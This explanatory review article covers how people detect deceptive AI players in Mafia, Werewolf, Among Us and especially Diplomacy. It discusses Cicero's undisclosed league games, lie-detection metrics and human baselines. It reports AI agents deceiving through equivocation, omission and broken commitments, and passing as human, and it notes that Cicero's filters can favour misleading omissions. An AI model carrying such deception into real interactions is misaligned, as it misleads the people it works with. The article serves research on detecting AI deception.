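# How well people detect deceptive AI players in social deduction and negotiation games

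## What counts as catching a deceptive AI in a game?

Social deduction games are group games in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, the rest try to work out who they are, and everyone is allowed to lie. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff invented in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different story, and Avalon and Among Us are later variations. Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, also allows lying. It has no secret team, but its players bargain in private and break their word when it helps them.

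AI systems now play social deduction and negotiation games, both against one another and alongside people. Most are language model agents, which are programs that give a large language model the game so far and have it write the next message or choose the next move. Researchers like using games to study deception because the roles and moves are recorded. It is harder to determine whether people caught the AI, because researchers have reported detection when a player notices which participant is a machine, which one belongs to the hostile team, or that a particular message was a lie.

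### The rules, and who knows what

In the version of Mafia that Kao, Vats and Davis used in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), two mafia members play against eight bystanders. The game starts with a day, when everyone writes in a shared chat for two and a half minutes and then votes to remove one player. The player with the most votes leaves, with ties settled at random, and their role becomes public. At night, the mafia members talk for a minute in a private channel and choose a bystander to kill. Days and nights alternate until the mafia win by making up half of the survivors, or until no mafia remain. The mafia know every role from the start. Bystanders know only their own role and the roles of players who have left, so they have to judge everyone else by what they write and how they vote.

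Werewolf usually adds special roles on the villagers' side. A Seer learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor shields one player from the wolves. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has both in an eight-player game with four plain villagers and two werewolves. The twelve-player Chinese version analysed in *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also has a witch, a hunter, a guard and a "wolf king" who can shoot someone on dying. These roles give wolves something specific to lie about. For example, a wolf can pose as the Seer and announce a false inspection. Honest players also have a reason to hide things, because a Seer who speaks up early becomes an obvious target.

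In Avalon, a Good majority and an Evil minority attempt up to five quests, and no player is eliminated. In each round a player proposes a party and everyone votes on whether to send it. If the proposal passes, each member of the party secretly votes for success or failure, and a single failure vote makes the quest fail. Good wins with three successes and Evil with three failures. Evil players generally know one another, while Good players know only their own roles. The full game also includes Merlin, a Good player who sees who is Evil and has to guide the others without being obvious about it. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) leaves Merlin out and uses four Good and two Evil players, with parties of two, three, four, three and four.

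Failed quests give players hard evidence, which they rarely get in Mafia. In an example from Rahimirad and colleagues, two of five players are Evil. A party of Alice and Bob fails its quest, and then a party of Carol and Dave fails. Each pair must contain one Evil player, so the others can be certain that Eve, who sat out both quests, is Good without judging anything the players said.

Diplomacy has seven players, each in charge of one power. Each turn, the players negotiate, mostly in private pairs, and then write secret orders that take effect all at once. The side with more units behind a move wins the disputed province, with no dice involved, so a player who wants to advance needs a neighbour to order a unit in support. Agreements are not binding, and a player wins by controlling more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. Everybody can see the board, but the players' intentions stay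 hidden until the orders appear. There is no single traitor to identify, since a player may be honest with one neighbour and lie to another in the same turn.

### Identity, role and lie

Identity detection means working out which player is an AI. Role detection means working out which player, human or AI, is a traitor (a secret member of the hostile team). Lie detection means judging whether a particular message is meant to deceive.

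Catching a deceptive AI can mean very different things, as an invented game of Mafia shows. Nine of the ten players are people, and the tenth, Nadia, is a language model agent. Nadia and a man called Oskar are the mafia. On the first day, Nadia joins the group in voting out Leo, a bystander. On the second day, Nadia writes, "I didn't vote for Leo." Later, Nadia adds that Oskar has hardly spoken, which is true.

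Ruth correctly decides that Nadia is the AI because of her tidy punctuation. But she thinks a chatbot would make a poor mafioso, believes Nadia's denial about Leo, and votes against Marek, a bystander. Marek thinks Nadia is a human who is a bit too keen to accuse other people. He correctly votes against her, but because he wrongly thinks her comment about Oskar is a lie. Ines scrolls back, finds Nadia's vote against Leo, and realises that the denial was false. She assumes Nadia is an embarrassed bystander and votes against someone else. Each player detects one of three things (that Nadia is an AI, that she is in the mafia, or that she lied) and misses the other two. An experimenter who asked about only one of these would count one player as a good detective and the other two as fooled.

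Researchers can design a game so that identifying the AI does not reveal its role. In the Mafia chat experiment in *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), for example, the AI could be either a mafia member or a bystander.

Identifying a player's role is harder to separate from detecting a lie, and some researchers deliberately treat the two as the same. Kao and colleagues had a model read game transcripts and guess who the traitors were. Because the mafia is a deceptive role, they defined everything its members wrote as a lie, and they treated the model's failures to identify the mafia as a sign of how well the mafia lied. Cui and colleagues do not do this with their Werewolf data, because a wolf may state facts and a villager may be sincerely mistaken. Their interpretation is safer. The model's stated reasons in the Mafia study included voting patterns as well as messages,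 so it could have identified a traitor without judging any of the traitor's messages to be false.

### Lies, broken commitments and omissions

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) told their Diplomacy players that a lie is typically something the speaker knows to be false and says in order to deceive the listener. Much deception doesn't fit that definition. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied Among Us, a game in which a few impostors kill crewmates who are busy with tasks, and all the survivors then meet to discuss and vote. An impostor who has just killed someone in another room and claims to have been in the medical bay is falsifying. One who mentions finishing some tasks but leaves out the killing nearby is concealing. One who says they were "near Storage earlier" but didn't really see anything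 is equivocating, the paper's word for vague talk that misleads while staying technically true.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) similarly distinguishes fabrication, omission and true statements that mislead, and finds that existing tests of AI deception overwhelmingly target fabrication. That is a serious gap if AI players behave as they did in Milkowski and Weninger's 1,100 games, where equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances and falsification 2.2%. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, and another model, Gemini, labelled the utterances, so the exact split may not carry over to other systems. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a 50-utterance sample, a higher rate than the 73% agreement between two human coders.

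A player breaks a commitment by not making a promised move. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) looks for broken commitments in Diplomacy by comparing what a player agreed to do with the orders that player finally submitted. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden but doesn't order the move, it has broken a commitment, whatever its intent. Germany may have planned a betrayal, or it may have gone to Denmark instead because France suddenly looked dangerous and forgotten to tell anyone. A player can also lie without breaking a commitment, for example about what a third country is plotting.

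An AI can pass as human without doing any of this. It can play an honest bystander and write nothing false about the game. How much its manner deceives the players depends on whether they knew beforehand that an AI was or might be among them. Eckhaus and colleagues told their players that one of them was an AI, but not which one.

The sources of truth differ as well, and so do the ways of finding out what players thought.

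| What a player might catch | What settles the truth | What reveals the player's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Which player is an AI | The researchers' records | An answer to a direct question, during or after play |
| Which player is a traitor | The game's list of roles | Votes, or an answer to a direct question |
| A lie | The sender's own label on the message | The receiver's label on the message |
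| A broken commitment | The promise, set beside the orders | The receiver's label on the message |
| A misleading omission | The sender's own label, or an outside judge's reading | The receiver's label on the message |

A game's own record shows roles, votes and moves, but not which statements were lies. Peskov and colleagues reasoned that an outsider can't know what a player meant, so they had players label their own messages. A bot held back each message until the sender had marked it as truthful or deceptive, and the recipient then marked it as believed or suspected. Senders had to choose one label even for long messages that mixed truth and falsehood, and those counted as lies, as did strategic omissions. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar method with their Werewolf agents, which label each of their own statements as honest or as omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication, while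 the other agents rate it. Unlike a person's label, which reports an intention, an agent's label is more text from the model that is playing, and nothing outside the model confirms it.

Broken commitments can be easy to identify between programs, since the orders are on record. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) had artificial agents agree on explicit contracts about joint plans, so any departure was clear. In free conversation, someone first has to work out what a player promised. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to do this. Of the broken commitments it flagged, 51% were real, and it found 71% of those that existed.

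### Chance levels

A detection rate means little without the chance level, which is the score random guessing would earn in the same game. Suppose a judge has to name the two mafia members among ten players. Of the 45 possible pairs, 16 contain one mafia member and one contains both, so a random pair includes at least one mafia member 37.8% of the time and is fully correct 2.2% of the time. Kao and colleagues, who call these scores single-match and exact-match accuracy, got nearly the same figures (37.77% and 2.20%) by simulating a million guesses. A judge who finds at least one mafia member in 40% of games is therefore barely beating chance, while one who names both in 10% of games is doing more than four times as well as chance.

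These chance levels depend on the number of players and mafia, and on who is guessing. With seven players and two mafia, a random pair includes at least one mafia member 52.4% of the time and is exactly right 4.8% of the time. A bystander in the ten-player game can rule themselves out, which raises that game's chance levels to 41.7% and 2.8%.

The chance of identifying the AI by guessing also depends on the number of players. The games of Eckhaus and colleagues averaged 7.70 players, including one AI, so a person choosing at random among the other 6.70 would be right 14.9% of the time. The chance was one in six in the smallest games, with seven players, and one in eleven in the largest, with twelve.

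### Base rates, precision, recall and F1

Measuring detection by single messages can also mislead, because most messages are honest. The base rate, here the share of messages that are lies, was close to 5% across the Diplomacy games that Peskov and colleagues collected. In the two games they set aside for testing, senders marked 207 of 2,475 messages as lies, or 8.4%.

In the study by Peskov and colleagues, recipients caught 42 of 207 lies. The researchers write that humans spot 88.3% of lies, and warn that this sounds better than it is. That figure fits their counts only as overall accuracy, the share of all messages, including honest ones, that recipients labelled correctly. A recipient who trusted every message would have scored 91.6% and caught no lies.

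Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches, in this instance 42 out of 207, or 20%. Precision is the share of accusations that are right. Working back from the published scores, the recipients accused about 166 messages, so their precision was 42 out of 166, or 25%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With these numbers the F1 is 0.225, which Peskov and colleagues report as 22.5 on a scale of 100. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so accusing everyone doesn't raise it much. A recipient who called every message a lie would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 8.4%. The ordinary average of those is 54%, but the F1 is 0.15. The human score of 0.225 is higher, but not much higher.

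F1 has no fixed chance level, however, and when the base rate is high, a player can score well by giving the same answer every time. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues set up, two to four people shared the seven seats with copies of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, and guessed which of their opponents were AI. With three people in a game, each faced four AIs among six opponents. A player who answered "AI" for all six would get a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 0.80. The same strategy would give an F1 of 0.91 with two people and 0.67 with four. An F1 of 0.8 would be extraordinary for detecting lies in Diplomacy, but a player in the three-person games could get that score for detecting AIs without reading a message.

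### Winning as a measure of deceiving

A traitor's win doesn't prove that it fooled anyone, so win counts alone aren't enough to measure how well players detect deception. Agarwal and colleagues criticize earlier Werewolf tests of language models for recording wins and eliminations but not which statements were lies or whether anyone caught them.

But a player can win through strategy rather than deception. Cicero won 20 of its 24 Diplomacy games against people, though it persuaded them less often than they persuaded one another. Diplomacy is an extreme case because much of it is tactics on a map, but Mafia has the same problem. An exact calculation using the rules of Kao and colleagues shows that two mafia members who never speak would win about 78% of games if the group voted out a random survivor each day. A mafia win rate of 75% would look like skilled deception, even though it is slightly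 lower than the silent pair's.

Team size can also affect who wins more than what players say does. In Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games, adding impostors sharply cut the crew's chances of winning, while the amount and type of deceptive language did not reliably predict the winner. Because teams win together, a mafia member whom everyone sees through on the first day still wins if their partner survives.

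## How well do people catch one another's lies in these games?

It is hard to judge how well people detect an AI's lies without knowing how well they detect one another's. The fullest evidence comes from human-only Diplomacy games run by Peskov and colleagues, who recorded both what each sender meant and what each recipient believed. Human-only games of Mafia and Werewolf provide a baseline for role detection, which is easier under some conditions.

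### Twelve games of Diplomacy

Peskov and colleagues recruited players from the online Diplomacy community. Some were top-ranked or had played more than 100 tournament games, others were committed beginners, and the average player had played over fifty games. The average player also claimed to be better than most at lying and at least average at spotting lies. A game could last a month. Players earned at least $40 for finishing, plus $24 for winning and $10 for telling the most lies that others believed, but nothing extra for correctly suspecting a lie.

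Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted these lies by keyword in *Should I Trust You?* and found that 286 concerned moves on the board, such as a false offer of support. Feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information each accounted for far fewer, and more than half fitted none of the categories.

For the two test games, in which recipients caught 42 of 207 lies, the published scores imply this breakdown.

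| | Recipient suspected a lie | Recipient believed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender lied | 42 | 165 | 207 |
| Sender told the truth | about 124 | about 2,144 | 2,268 |

Recipients detected lies better than chance, but they still believed four out of five. If they had placed their 166 suspicions at random, about 14 would have fallen on lies, and they caught three times that many. Their F1 score was 0.225, compared with about 0.14 for someone who tosses a coin for every message.

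Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) separately found a similar result in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*. For the 915 messages to or from the winner of one of these test games, they calculated an F1 of 0.247 for the recipients, against 0.093 for random guessing.

The players suspected about as many lies as were told, but they were bad at telling which messages were lies. In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used to train their lie-detection programs, senders marked 591 messages as lies and recipients suspected 566.

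In one game, senders marked 8% of their messages as lies. Recipients suspected 3%, and those were rarely the actual lies. Italy offered England a long-term alliance against France, mixing several small truths with one large lie. It later persuaded England to betray its old ally Germany, then attacked England. When Italy became too strong, its four remaining opponents joined forces, and Italy told each of them separately that it would accept a five-way draw. The four marked these messages as truthful despite Italy's record, and Italy went on to attack and eliminate Austria.

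Players do sometimes learn from experience. In another game, Russia broke two promises in a row, and the other players assumed its excuses and apologies were lies. That time, their suspicion came from what Russia had done on the board.

### What the programs caught, and the balance of power

Peskov and colleagues also trained programs to find the lies. The best was a neural network that processes a message word by word, along with the earlier messages in the conversation and the balance of power, measured as the sender's supply centres minus the recipient's. It was slightly better than the human recipients at detecting lies, with an F1 score of 0.270 compared with 0.225. The people were slightly ahead on the average of the F1 scores for lies and truthful messages, at 0.581 to 0.572. Peskov and colleagues reasonably conclude that the program does nearly as well as human players.

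The program and the people mostly caught different lies. In the researchers' breakdown of the 207 test lies, the program caught 38 and the recipients 42, but only ten were the same, and both missed 137. Recipients could check a claim with a third player, which helped them catch lies about what someone else had said. Long apologies and promises of lasting alliance were less likely to mislead the program than the recipients.

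Peskov and colleagues included the balance of power because a stronger player may feel freer to lie to a weaker neighbour. They tested this only by checking whether adding the difference in supply centres improved their programs' scores. The average F1 rose by 0.001 for a program based on lists of telltale words, by 0.006 for one that used all the words in a message, and by 0.014 for the neural network. These small gains don't show the direction of the effect, and the researchers don't report whether stronger players lied more or whether people were worse at catching their lies. The effect of power on human lie detection is therefore still unknown, although the public *Diplomacy* dataset includes the score difference for each message, so somebody could check.

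### Finding the traitor in Mafia and Werewolf

Mafia players know that there are traitors, usually know how many, and must vote against somebody every day, while Diplomacy players never have to accuse anyone.

For *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recruited 460 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed 44 games with 421 players. A typical game had two mafia members and seven or eight bystanders. The players were strangers with fake names, and they wrote only about 49 messages per game in their short daily chats.

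The mafia won about two-thirds of the games. Ibraheem and colleagues do not report the share of votes that hit a mafia member, so the win rate is the closest measure of how well the bystanders did. Interpreting it requires knowing how often the mafia would win if nobody could detect anything. Migdał (2010) studied that case in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* by assuming all votes are random.

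How often the mafia would win if the group removed a random survivor each day depends on the number of players and on whether the game starts with a day or a night. The instructions that Ibraheem and colleagues gave their players suggest that it started with a night. In that case, two mafia members would win 70% of ten-player games and 84% of nine-player games. The difference is this large because the mafia win once they make up half of the survivors, so the number of bystanders matters a lot at the end.

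The human bystanders therefore did only slightly better than choosing at random, if at all. With only 44 games, the standard error on the mafia's win rate is about seven percentage points, so a true rate of 70% or more is quite possible. But the mafia in real games also vote, and they know whom to protect, so bystanders who match the random benchmark despite those votes must be detecting something.

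The chat did contain some evidence about roles. Ibraheem and colleagues trained programs on 39 of the games and tested them on the other five, which is a very small test set. Their two best programs had an F1 of 0.50 for identifying mafia members from what players wrote, compared with 0.26 for random guessing.

Kao and colleagues later gave 28 of the same human games to their machine judge, the model that reads transcripts and names two suspects. It named at least one mafia member in 58.6% of its attempts and both in 12.6%, compared with 40.3% and 2.6% for random guessing. It named at least one in 46% of games after one day of play and in 74% after three days. These attempts overlap because the judge read each game once for every day it lasted. Neither team asked people to read the transcripts and name the mafia members, so we don't know how well human readers would do.

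Experienced Werewolf players did far better than the strangers in Mafia. To train a Werewolf-playing AI, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, collected games from 17 experienced players, some of whom had played over a thousand times. Each game had nine players, three of them werewolves, and the villagers' side included a Seer, a Witch and a Guard. In the 51 games kept for testing, the villagers cast 76.7% of their votes against werewolves.

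On the first day, if the wolves have killed someone overnight, a villager picking at random from the seven other survivors would hit a wolf 43% of the time. That chance changes as players leave, but it rarely goes above 60%. The players also recorded guesses about one another's sides, and 76.1% were right. At the start of a game, a villager who called everyone good would be right 62.5% of the time, because three of the eight others are wolves. The players' F1 for identifying werewolves was 0.742, compared with 0.55 for a villager who called everyone a wolf.

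People can be quite good at finding traitors, at least when they are experts with a Seer on their side. The villagers can build on the roles the Seer uncovers instead of relying on impressions, and experienced players call someone the Seer has cleared "Goldwater". Votes also depend on one another, because one convincing Seer can lead the whole village to vote for the right person. These players also had to write down their reasons for every vote, which may have made them more careful. Ye and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, so their results can't show how much of the gap comes from skill and how much from the extra information.

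### Why so many lies get through

People are also poor at catching lies outside games. In the experiments on judging statements that Bond and DePaulo reviewed in 2006, people were right 54% of the time on average, and guessing would get 50%. In Diplomacy, at least four possible explanations could account for why practised players miss so many lies, and researchers have tested some of them far more than others.

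One possible reason people miss so many lies is that lies are rare. Peskov and colleagues connect their results to the "veracity effect", people's tendency to be better at recognising truths than lies because they mostly believe what they hear. Recipients in the test games suspected 20% of the lies and 5.5% of the honest messages, and 25% of their suspicions were right. If half of all messages had been lies and recipients had behaved the same way, 79% of their suspicions would have been right, but they would still have missed 80% of the lies. Rarity explains why their suspicions were so often wrong, but doesn't directly explain why they believed so much. It could do so indirectly, if people stop looking for something they seldom meet. Testing that would require games with different amounts of lying, and none of these researchers set the amount.

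Another explanation is that players mix lies with truth over a long relationship. In a sample conversation from the public *Diplomacy* dataset, Russia lies to Turkey twice, first when it proposes an alliance and soon afterwards when it agrees to keep both their fleets out of the Black Sea. Turkey believes both lies. Russia's other five messages are true, and the last one apologises for an earlier attack. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar exchange between long-standing allies. Germany proposes a joint plan, and Austria warmly agrees, calls Germany "Bruder", and then immediately betrays its unsuspecting ally.

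The evidence on this explanation is indirect. When Peskov and colleagues let their neural network read the earlier messages in a conversation, its average F1 rose from 0.538 to 0.558. This suggests the history of a relationship contains useful clues, but it doesn't show that a friendly history makes people less suspicious. A better test would compare how often people catch lies from new contacts and from old allies. The dataset allows this because it records the order of the messages, but Peskov and colleagues don't report the comparison.

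A third explanation is that accusing an honest ally is risky. This is very plausible in Diplomacy, where a player can hardly advance without a neighbour's support and may lose that support by doubting the neighbour openly. Nobody has tested this directly, and the way Peskov and colleagues measured suspicion gives some reason for doubt. Recipients gave their verdicts to a bot, so they could mark a message as a lie and still answer politely. Fear of offending an ally might stop players from asking awkward questions, but it is a weaker reason for labelling a message wrongly.

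Banerjee and colleagues brought in three expert Diplomacy players who had no stake in the game. The experts read the conversations, saw the orders that followed, and commented on a list of suspected lies that GPT-3 had drawn up. GPT-4 then revised the list using their comments. With the most helpful expert's comments, the revised list had an F1 of about 0.23, slightly below the 0.247 of the people who had received the messages. With comments written by GPT-4 instead, the score was about 0.30. So having no stake in the game and seeing the orders did not lead to better detection. This is only a rough test, since GPT-4 produced the final list and may have used good comments poorly.

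The fourth explanation, that many lies leave little trace in the message, has the most evidence. Programs also miss most of the lies, even though they have no allies to offend and never get tired. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses Cicero's estimates of what each move is worth to flag proposals that look too good to be true. In a sample of 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it raised one false alarm, far better than the human recipients did. But it caught only 24% of the lies, and 41 of the 61 it missed contained no concrete proposal for it to evaluate.

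Being more suspicious isn't enough to detect lies reliably either. The same researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, to judge the messages with the help of Cicero's predicted moves. It flagged 45.5% of the messages as lies and caught 55% of the actual lies, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies. Its F1 score was 0.16, slightly above the 0.14 expected from coin tosses.

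Peskov and colleagues also trained programs to predict which messages the recipients would suspect, whether or not they were lies. These programs had F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.12 for random guessing. People's suspicions apparently depended very little on anything the programs could detect in the wording. They may have depended on the board or on what other players had said in private, which is information that a program reading one conversation at a time doesn't have.

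## What happened when an AI negotiated with people in Diplomacy?

In 2022, researchers at Meta entered their AI, Cicero, in an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players, and hardly anyone suspected it was a machine. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues published a test in which people knew that machines were playing and had to say which players were machines and which messages were lies. The human players suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as one another's, although Cicero seems to have broken its promises less often than they did.

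Cicero belongs to an earlier generation of AI. Its language model was small even for its time, with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Cicero could only play Diplomacy. But researchers have studied its games with people far more closely than those of any later system.

### How Cicero turned a plan into a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, built Cicero from a planner, which chooses moves, and a language model, which writes to the other players. They trained the language model on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games on webDiplomacy. The planner steers the language model with an "intent": the moves Cicero plans to make and the moves it is trying to get the message's recipient to make.

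If Cicero is playing Italy and is about to write to Austria, it first predicts what every player will probably do, based on the board and its conversations. Its planner then looks for Italy's best orders against those predictions, while staying fairly close to how people play. It also picks the plausible Austrian orders that would help Italy most. If these orders have Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austrian support, the language model writes a message asking Austria for that support.

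Most of Cicero's draft messages never reached a player. In a supplement to the article, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe several filters. Sixteen classifiers screened drafts for nonsense and rejected 53% of them in live games. One filter removed drafts that made Cicero's own planned move seem less likely, since those probably contradicted the plan. Another removed drafts that would put Cicero at a disadvantage, for example by warning a neighbour of an attack.

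This design makes lying harder but doesn't rule it out. Cicero writes about the moves it plans at that moment, so it can't easily promise one thing while planning another. But it makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the deadline it plays the latest one, even if it told people something different earlier. The filter for contradictions also missed some messages. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught about 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan.

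The filter that blocks messages likely to hurt Cicero's position makes Cicero more likely to leave things out, which can mislead people without any false statement. When Cicero plans to attack a neighbour, a frank message would reveal the attack, so the filter tends to block that message and allow one that doesn't mention the attack. Brown and colleagues defend this by comparing Diplomacy to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play Rock.

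### Forty games against people who didn't know

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league against 82 different people. It held one of the seven seats in each game and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 per game. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so that a game could finish within two hours. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

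The website's users are told that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game include AI players. Meta's researchers did not tell players that an AI was in their game. Brown and colleagues gave two reasons for this. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human in a blind test, and they expected that players who knew about it would try to find it and then favour or shun it. They expected this because several players in their earlier experiment, which used a version of Diplomacy without messages, said they had tried to find the agent to attack it, though they often couldn't. After the league games, the researchers told everyone who had played with Cicero and asked for consent to publish the conversations.

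Bakhtin and colleagues report that no in-game message suggested that a player believed they were playing with an AI. One player wrote in a post-game chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this didn't lead other players in the league to identify Cicero as an AI.

These results show that Cicero didn't give itself away badly enough for people to remark on it, but some players may still have had doubts. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that Meta's team asked players afterwards whether any opponent had been a computer, but Bakhtin and colleagues report only what people typed in the chat, not any answers to that question. A player who suspected an AI had little reason to say so. Judging by the earlier experiment, some would have kept quiet and attacked.

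The short turns probably helped Cicero pass as human. It sometimes contradicted itself. In a practice game with one of the researchers, it played Austria and urged Italy to move to Venice, then later told Italy that it disliked the idea. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that such mistakes raised little suspicion because players were in a hurry and sometimes make similar mistakes themselves. They expect longer negotiations to be a harder test. The team also worried that unnatural message timing would expose the program, so they had it wait at least 15 seconds before sending each message.

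### Twenty-four games against people who knew

Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Over 24 games, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league. The researchers told the players beforehand that they would be playing with a computer, and asked them during the game to guess whether each opponent was human.

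Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the accuracy of the guesses with an F1 score, which averaged 0.58 after the first turn of movement and rose throughout the game to 0.81 by the end. People who had never played against Cicero reached 0.77, and those who had did better. They conclude that people can reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero, and that it can no longer pass as human once people know such programs might be present.

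An F1 score describes one class at a time, and the researchers don't say whether theirs is for spotting AIs or for spotting humans. It is probably for spotting AIs, because the caption to their graph refers to players correctly identifying others as Cicero. If so, the final score is about what a player would get by calling everybody an AI.

Across all 24 games, 63% to 68% of the opponents that people had to judge were copies of Cicero, depending on how many games had two, three or four people. Always answering "AI" would therefore give an F1 between 0.78 and 0.81, while tossing a coin for each opponent would give about 0.57, almost the same as the players' average after the first turn.

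The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could therefore mean that people learned to tell Cicero from a human, or only that they became more willing to answer "AI". In a game with three people and four Ciceros, a careful player who named only two AIs, both correctly, would score 0.67, less than a player who accused everyone. Returning players' advantage is ambiguous for the same reason. They may have learned to recognise Cicero's style, or learned from earlier games that it played most of the seats.

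If the scores are for spotting humans instead, they are much more impressive. Calling everyone human would score only about 0.5, so a score of 0.81 would mean that people could tell humans from AIs. Separate counts of right and wrong guesses about humans and AIs would show what the scores measure, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't give them. In their survey after play, 12 of 42 respondents agreed that they were able to identify all the AIs, 14 disagreed and 16 chose the middle of the scale.

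### Did telling people make the difference?

Players treated Cicero differently from the way they treated each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divided both counts by all the messages that people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the number sent to each kind of recipient gives 5.3% and 2.0%, which is still a large gap. People also took up 21.1% of other people's suggestions, but only 10.9% of Cicero's.

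*Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where some of the researchers work, says that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI. The published figures don't quite show that, because they compare lies by recipient rather than before and after a player recognised Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to it because they thought it wouldn't hold a grudge.

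That explanation requires players to have had some idea of which opponents were AI, which is some evidence that they could detect it. But people might also lie more to whoever is beating them, and Cicero was usually stronger. For example, people playing Austria finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, while Cicero averaged 7.9 as Austria. A player losing to Cicero might well distrust it without guessing that it was a machine.

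Comparing the two tests suggests that disclosure matters a great deal, but they differ in too many other ways to measure its effect.

| | Meta's league, 2022 | Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 40 | 24 |
| Seats held by Cicero in each game | 1 of 7 | 3 to 5 of 7 |
| Negotiation time per turn | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| What players knew | The website takes part in AI research | A computer is in this game |
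| How researchers looked for suspicion | Messages in the chat | A guess about each opponent |
| Result | One player voiced a suspicion after a game | F1 of 0.81 at the end |

By the second test, Diplomacy players could also have read about Cicero, and playing against several copies in one game gave them more chances to notice the same habits. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to run otherwise identical games, tell only some of the players that AI was involved, and ask everyone whether their opponents were human, though the question would hint that some might not be.

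Players' attitudes differed between the two tests, at least as the researchers describe them. Meta (2022) reported in its announcement that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. In the survey by Wongkamjan and colleagues, 22 of 42 respondents disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 13 disagreed that they had been able to with the other players. The survey can't show how much the label "AI" contributed, but the result fits what Meta's researchers feared would happen if they told people that Cicero was an AI.

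Cicero won 20 of the 24 games even though the human players knew about it. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance.

### How well people caught lies

People labelled each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. Cicero's messages have no sender labels, so only messages between people have labels from both the sender and the recipient.

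| Sender and recipient | Messages | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient | Flagged as broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 273 (5.3%) | No labels | 63 (1.2%) |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | No labels | 1,005 (14.4%) | 53 (0.76%) |

In the messages between people, recipients caught five lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues give this as 0.2%, which is the share of all messages. For lie detection, the useful figures are these:

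Recall = 5 / 45 = 11%

Precision = 5 / 162 = 3%

F1 = 2 × 5 / (45 + 162) = 0.048

If recipients had placed their 162 suspicions at random, they would have caught about 3.2 lies on average (162 × 45 / 2,276). Chance alone would produce five or more correct suspicions about one time in five, so these results are not good evidence that people could detect one another's lies.

They did much worse than the players in Peskov and colleagues' study, who caught 20% of lies and were right 25% of the time when they suspected one. Those players had weeks to think about one another, while the players here had ten minutes a turn and had to reply to several AIs that sent many messages. Lies were also rarer here, which lowers precision even if people are just as good at spotting them. The labels may explain part of the difference too, because senders here could mark a half-true message "neutral", whereas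 Peskov and colleagues made senders choose between truth and lie. With only 45 lies in the sample, the difference in recall could also be partly chance.

People suspected 1,005 of Cicero's messages, but nobody knows how many of those suspicions were right, so precision and recall can't be calculated. The researchers recorded Cicero's intents and used them to measure persuasion. Comparing each message with the intent behind it would at least show whether Cicero was contradicting its own plan.

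### Suspicion and broken commitments

Wongkamjan and colleagues used broken commitments as a partial substitute. Their detection program flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. By this measure, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other, yet people suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected other people.

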